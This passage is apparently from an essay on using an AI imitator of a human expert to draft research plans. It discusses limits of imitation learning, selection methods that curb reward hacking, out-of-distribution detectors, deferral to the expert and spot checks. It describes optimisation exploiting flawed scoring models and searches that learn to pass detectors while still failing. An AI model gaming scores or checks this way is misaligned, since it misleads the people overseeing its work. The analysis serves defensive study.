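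A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* raises a related worry about what an imitator learns first. An imitator cannot distinguish the important details of a person from the unimportant ones, so it may use its capacity on irrelevant quirks and model her values and strategic reasoning poorly. It could easily fail to learn when she would be suspicious, because students and colleagues seldom give her reason to be.

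A long exchange in 2025 about a plan for building safe AI advisers addressed whether an imitator could also copy how a person learns. Under the plan, a person works with an adviser slightly more intelligent than herself, following rules meant to keep bad advice from harming her. Developers record their work together, train an imitator on it, and have the imitator replace her in the next round. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, objected that imitation captures a person at one moment but not the way she works things out over weeks and months, so each round of imitation would lose something essential.

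The plan's proponent replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes answered with a test in which AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, trains at chess from beginner to grandmaster strength, a rating of about 2500. A second model is trained to imitate the whole course of this improvement. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are then fixed, and it is left to continue. Byrnes asked whether it would go on to reach 3500, far beyond any human player.

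The proponent at first agreed that it certainly would not. He later said that a future imitation learner could do it, if it had access to a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. He had in mind an imitator that changes its own weights as it runs, in whatever way best reproduces how a person's thinking changes. Byrnes had warned that once a developer adds a separate learning method to an imitator, arguments for the safety of pure imitation no longer apply to the result. The proponent insisted that his learner would have no goal except imitation.

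Byrnes makes his case at length in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He grants that an ideal imitation learner with unlimited computing power could copy how a person learns, by searching every possible learning procedure for the right one. But a language model's weights stay fixed after training, so its temporary activity alone would have to reproduce what a brain achieves by changing itself over a long time. In his example, a model can imitate Joe as he is today and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning that happened during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to a field absent from its training data.

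A commenter objected that a model can write notes to itself, such as where to look first the next time it meets a certain bug. Byrnes replied with another thought experiment, in which a model is trained on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given a linear algebra textbook to read. He predicts that the model could not build on the material, because each idea depends on earlier ones and the model has to make sense of all of them afresh every time it produces a word. He expects its own notes to be as unintelligible to it as the textbook. Similarly, a student who sent her finished notes back to herself at the start of the course would still need weeks to learn the subject.

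The commenter was not convinced. He argued that a model might learn to write explanations suited to its own way of processing text, and to look for a better explanation when one fails. Later words could then build on earlier ones without changing the model's weights. He agreed that current models are bad at this. Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method from February 2026 in which a second network converts a document into small changes to a model's weights. Byrnes did not count this as the kind of learning he meant. Nobody in the discussion had run the linear algebra experiment, so its outcome remains a prediction.

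Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a search that takes an afternoon. To notice a repeated question, the expert needs to remember that she has seen it before, and a written record can supply that fact to an imitator. Byrnes himself distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, and his argument gives no reason to think that an imitator with a record would miss the repetition.

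A real human's ability to learn matters more in a search that lasts months. After a year of writing plans on the same topic, an expert might understand it better, recognise leading questions by their style, and no longer make some of her old mistakes. The imitator would still answer as she did when the team collected its data. The team could retrain it every month on her new answers, but its improvement would then depend on her learning, which is slow.

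## What limits the damage?

Most remedies address only one kind of error. For example, selecting plans more carefully can limit the harm from a flawed scoring model, but it can't show whether the expert would have written any of the plans. The team needs protection against both scoring error and imitation error, and a way to notice when that protection has failed.

### Selecting less greedily

Quantilizers and soft best-of-N reduce scoring error by not always taking the top-scoring answer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how well any selection method can do. For a single query, they define ε² as the average squared difference between score and true value over the model's ordinary answers. When ε is small, the scores are accurate for typical answers but can still be badly wrong for a few rare ones.

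The result also depends on coverage, which describes how readily the imitator already writes the kind of answer the team wants. Let m(y) be the imitator's probability of writing answer y, and g(y) the probability for an ideal writer whom the team would like to match. Then

C = average of g(y)/m(y) over the ideal writer's answers

If the ideal writer produces only the best 1% of the imitator's plans, in the same proportions, it is 100 times as likely as the imitator to produce each of them, so C is 100. A larger C means worse coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method has cases in which it falls short of the ideal writer by at least ¼·√(C·ε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the minimum shortfall in those cases is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

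For best-of-N on the same scale, they prove that the shortfall is at most about

C·log(1/ε²)/N + √(N·ε²)

leaving out constants, once N is large enough compared with C. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good plan. The second term grows, because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely and can therefore multiply the average squared error by up to N. Suppose the scoring model is right about every plan except 1 in 400, which is worthless but gets the top score. Then ε is 0.05. A single plan is almost never the worthless kind, but the best of 400 is worthless 63% of the time.

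Even the ideal N leaves best-of-N short of the theoretical limit in some cases, because N does two jobs. The team needs a large N to find good plans and a small N to avoid overrated ones. The pessimistic rule that Huang and colleagues propose separates the two. It gives each answer the new probability

m(y) × max(0, (S(y) − λ)/β)

where S(y) is the score. The team chooses β, and λ is the cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. Answers below it are never selected, and the best-scoring answer becomes ten times as likely as before, whether the team samples a hundred plans or ten thousand. In practice, a program estimates λ from the sampled scores, then goes through the samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. Extra samples make this procedure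 more accurate but no greedier.

With the right β, the rule matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. The right β depends on C and ε, which the team is unlikely to know, but for any fixed β the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a small language model and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

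| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The rule clearly helped with OASST, the smallest reward model, and made little difference with the others. The comparison also favours the rule, because the researchers used the best β for it but didn't look for the best N. They suspect the gaps are small because these answers are either right or wrong, and well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case.

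Adam Block, one of the researchers, later questioned the theory's assumptions in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-N selects, so Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the scores and the true values disagree about which of two typical answers is better. They judge a method by how often its answer beats a typical one. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the earlier pessimistic rule can do arbitrarily worse than their alternative, which penalises selection for raising an answer's probability by more than a set factor. They agree that best-of-N goes wrong when N is too large.

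All of these results concern one fixed query. After forty rewrites of the query, the scoring model may be much less accurate on the imitator's typical plans than it was for the plain question, so a β that suited the plain question may be far too small.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call the pessimistic rule too conservative because it treats all unlikely answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly. Their method, "caution", lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the reward model's usual inputs.

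One method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The training uses ordinary answers from the language model and needs no human ratings. The second network should predict well for answers like those it trained on and badly for unusual ones, so its squared prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's score and selects the answer with the highest result. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used similar prediction errors to reward exploration of new situations, whereas this method uses them as a penalty to encourage caution.

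Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with OASST. They trained the second network only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
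| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Score and penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. In the paper's table, accuracy still falls 1.5 points from its peak, although the text describes it as rising steadily with N. On the harder tasks, the scores were so poor that ignoring them and picking the most familiar answer would have worked best.

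Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the caution penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format for the final number, an error a simple program could have caught. Yu and colleagues describe the penalty as favouring answers in the expected format.

The second network can also be too accurate. Larger versions reproduced the reward model's representations more closely but lowered accuracy on the problems, apparently because they predicted unusual answers well too. For research plans, the penalty lowers the score of an unfamiliar plan whether the unfamiliarity comes from exploiting the scoring model or from a new idea.

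### Keeping the queries familiar

The team can reduce imitation error by widening the range of questions in the training data. Similarly, a more varied simulated customer made Zeng and colleagues' agent less dependent on one model. The team can also keep its search close to the questions the imitator was trained on. The safest option is to choose only among questions that students really sent, but then the team can't improve their wording.

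A looser version lets the team rewrite the question but rejects rewrites that look unusual. The probability that a language model assigns to the query's text is a poor test of this. A polished page of instructions is easy to predict word by word even if no student would ever send it, while a hurried student's question, with its typing errors and private abbreviations, may be assigned a much lower probability.

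*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the probability that a general language model assigns to a text with the probability that the same model assigns after further training on the familiar kind of text. The higher the ratio of the first to the second, the more unusual the text is for that setting. The numbers below are invented.

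| Query | General model | Model trained on the students' questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished page of instructions | 10^−40 | 10^−46 | 10^6 |
| Hurried student's question | 10^−60 | 10^−50 | 10^−10 |

A filter based only on the probability under either model would accept the page and reject the student. The ratio correctly marks the page as the unusual one. To use the ratio, the team would need to train a model on the questions themselves, because an imitator trained only to predict the expert's answers has not learned which questions are common.

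In one test, the familiar texts were posts from internet newsgroups and the unfamiliar ones were sentences from film reviews. Given one text of each kind, plain probability identified the film sentence as the unfamiliar one only 0.8% of the time, far worse than guessing, while the ratio was right almost every time. Length probably explains much of plain probability's poor result, because each extra word lowers a text's probability and the film sentences are short. With full-length film reviews, plain probability was right about 76% of the time.

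The ratio is less useful for short questions because they contain too little information. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the specialised model answer and then examine the question and answer together. In their example, someone asks a model trained on mathematics problems whether the United States has nuclear power plants. The model calculates 60% of 50 states and answers "30", a strange answer which shows that the question was outside its range.

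*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found a similar problem with a model trained to summarise BBC articles. Judged by the probability the model gave to its own summaries, CNN and Daily Mail articles looked slightly more familiar than BBC articles, even though it summarised some CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Ren and colleagues got better results by comparing the model's internal representation of an article with its representations of BBC articles and of general web text. This picked out the CNN or Daily Mail article 83% of the time, and 96% when they used the representation of the summary instead.

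They used the same measure to decide when a model should decline to answer. But the measure failed on legal texts given to a translation model, perhaps because the texts shared many words with the training data.

In all these tests, the unusual texts came from other datasets, and no search had adapted them to evade the detector. If the team discards every query the detector flags and keeps rewriting the rest, the search in effect also selects for queries that pass the detector. It may then find queries that the detector classifies as familiar but that still make the imitator fail.

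### Handing uncertain questions to the expert

A system could also send the question to the expert when the imitator is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator does this when its plausible models of the expert disagree. Suppose two models remain plausible. One predicts that she would choose design A with probability 0.7 and design B with probability 0.3, and the other predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator uses the lower figure for each design, so it chooses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.3, the system asks her.

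In theory, this method suits a query search unusually well, because its guarantees hold for any sequence of questions, including questions chosen in light of earlier answers. They require only that neither the questions nor the expert's behaviour depend on whether she or the imitator gave the earlier answers. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the imitator asks her shrinks over time. The probability that the true model of her stays among those the imitator considers is also at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight the true model had at the start and α is the threshold for taking a model seriously. If w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, that probability is at least 99%.

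A smaller α makes it safer to assume that the true model is still included, but it weakens the other guarantees, including the limit on the probability of events that would have been unlikely with the human in charge. In the paper's toy example, with α = 10^−14, that limit is below 1 only if the event's probability under the human is less than about e^(−6 × 10^19), and no realistic event is that improbable. The toy imitator did well in 20 runs, so the method may work much better than the proof guarantees, but the proof doesn't give the team a usable safety margin.

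Cohen and colleagues' proof requires that one candidate model match the human exactly. They concede that in many settings none will, and they can offer no general advice on estimating w. Engineers have built simpler versions without such proofs. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Menda and others that asked the human when several imitators disagreed enough. Menda and others found that their imitator became more robust.

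If the team scores a request for help like any other answer, selection can remove it as easily as it removes "I don't know". The search may then settle on wordings that make the imitator confidently wrong. The team should decide whether a query needs the expert before scoring any answers, and it shouldn't keep rewriting the query until the imitator stops asking for help.

### Comparing two imitators

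The team may be able to detect errors without consulting the expert by training a second imitator. The team runs the search on the first imitator, then gives the final query to both. If their recommendations differ more than they usually do on ordinary questions, the team discards the query or sends it to the expert. It should compare the main recommendations rather than the wording, because even the expert would phrase the same plan differently on different days.

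How well a second imitator catches the first one's mistakes depends on how many of those mistakes it shares. Suppose the first imitator is wrong on 40 of 100 final queries, and the second makes the same mistake on 8 of those. If the second is right on all the others, the two disagree on 32 queries. Discarding these leaves the team with 68, of which 8, or about 12%, are wrong. That is much better than 40%, but the two models agree on those 8 wrong answers, which makes them look more reliable.

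Two imitators that started from the same language model and learned from the same 20,000 answers will probably share many errors. Training each on half the answers would make their errors more independent, but each would have less to learn from. Starting from different language models would also help, though both would still inherit gaps in the expert's records, such as the questions she never answered in writing. Similarly, according to Yu and colleagues, a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others found that combining several reward models, which score answers, reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

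The team should keep the second imitator out of the search. If the search rewards queries on which the two imitators agree, it may move towards queries where both make the same error.

### Checking the queries that the search selected

Each of these remedies can fail without the team noticing. The team has to check with the expert, and it matters which questions it sends her. Suppose the imitator agrees with her on 99% of random questions from her students and on 60% of the queries that the search selects, and the team sends her 50 of each.

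| | Random questions | Selected queries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disagreements | 0.5 | 20 |
| Chance of finding none | 61% | practically zero |
| Likely range | 0 or 1 (91% of the time) | 13 to 27 (97% of the time) |

With only the random questions, the team would most likely see perfect agreement and conclude that the imitator is excellent, which is true for such questions. Even asking 50,000 of them would only measure the 99% more precisely, and the team would still know nothing about the 60%.

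If the expert disagrees on 20 of the 50 selected queries, the team can put the true rate of agreement at roughly 46% to 72%, which is imprecise but enough to show a serious problem. A smaller sample would often be enough. If the true rate is 60%, the chance of seeing no disagreement in ten selected queries is only 0.6%. If each plan takes the expert a day, the team could find the problem in two working weeks instead of ten.

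These figures assume that the selected queries come from separate searches. The team also needs a fixed standard for what counts as agreement, and should apply it without knowing which queries the search selected. If the team uses her answers to improve the imitator or change the search, it needs new queries for the next check, for the same reason that analysts need fresh data after adapting their analysis to an old set.

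The best time to check is during the search. The team could send her ten queries after five rounds, ten more after twenty and ten more after forty, and go back to an earlier round if agreement has dropped. Ten queries would reveal a fall to 60% but could easily miss a fall from 99% to 95%.

### What the remedies cost

The team began searching to find better plans than the imitator typically writes, but each remedy makes some of those plans harder to find. Suppose the imitator writes one outstanding plan in 10,000. Picking the best of 10,000 samples could return such a plan up to 63% of the time. A selection rule that makes no answer more than ten times as likely as the imitator does will return one at most 0.1% of the time. The same cap applies to rare failures, because the rule doesn't distinguish them from rare successes.

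Limiting the search to familiar queries has a similar drawback, since the best way to ask the expert for a plan may be one that no student has thought of. If the team discards queries on which two imitators disagree, it will lose some that the first imitator answered correctly. Sending every doubtful query to the expert avoids that loss but takes up the expert's time, which the imitator was supposed to save. The team can recover some of the gain by checking promising but unusual queries with the expert instead of rejecting them automatically.

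None of this removes the expert's own weaknesses, such as her habit of allowing too little time to recruit participants. Both imitators will probably agree on the short schedule, and the query may look ordinary. When the team sends it to her, she will write a plan with the same schedule, and the check will count this as agreement. To find the mistake, the team would have to compare her earlier schedules with how long recruitment took.
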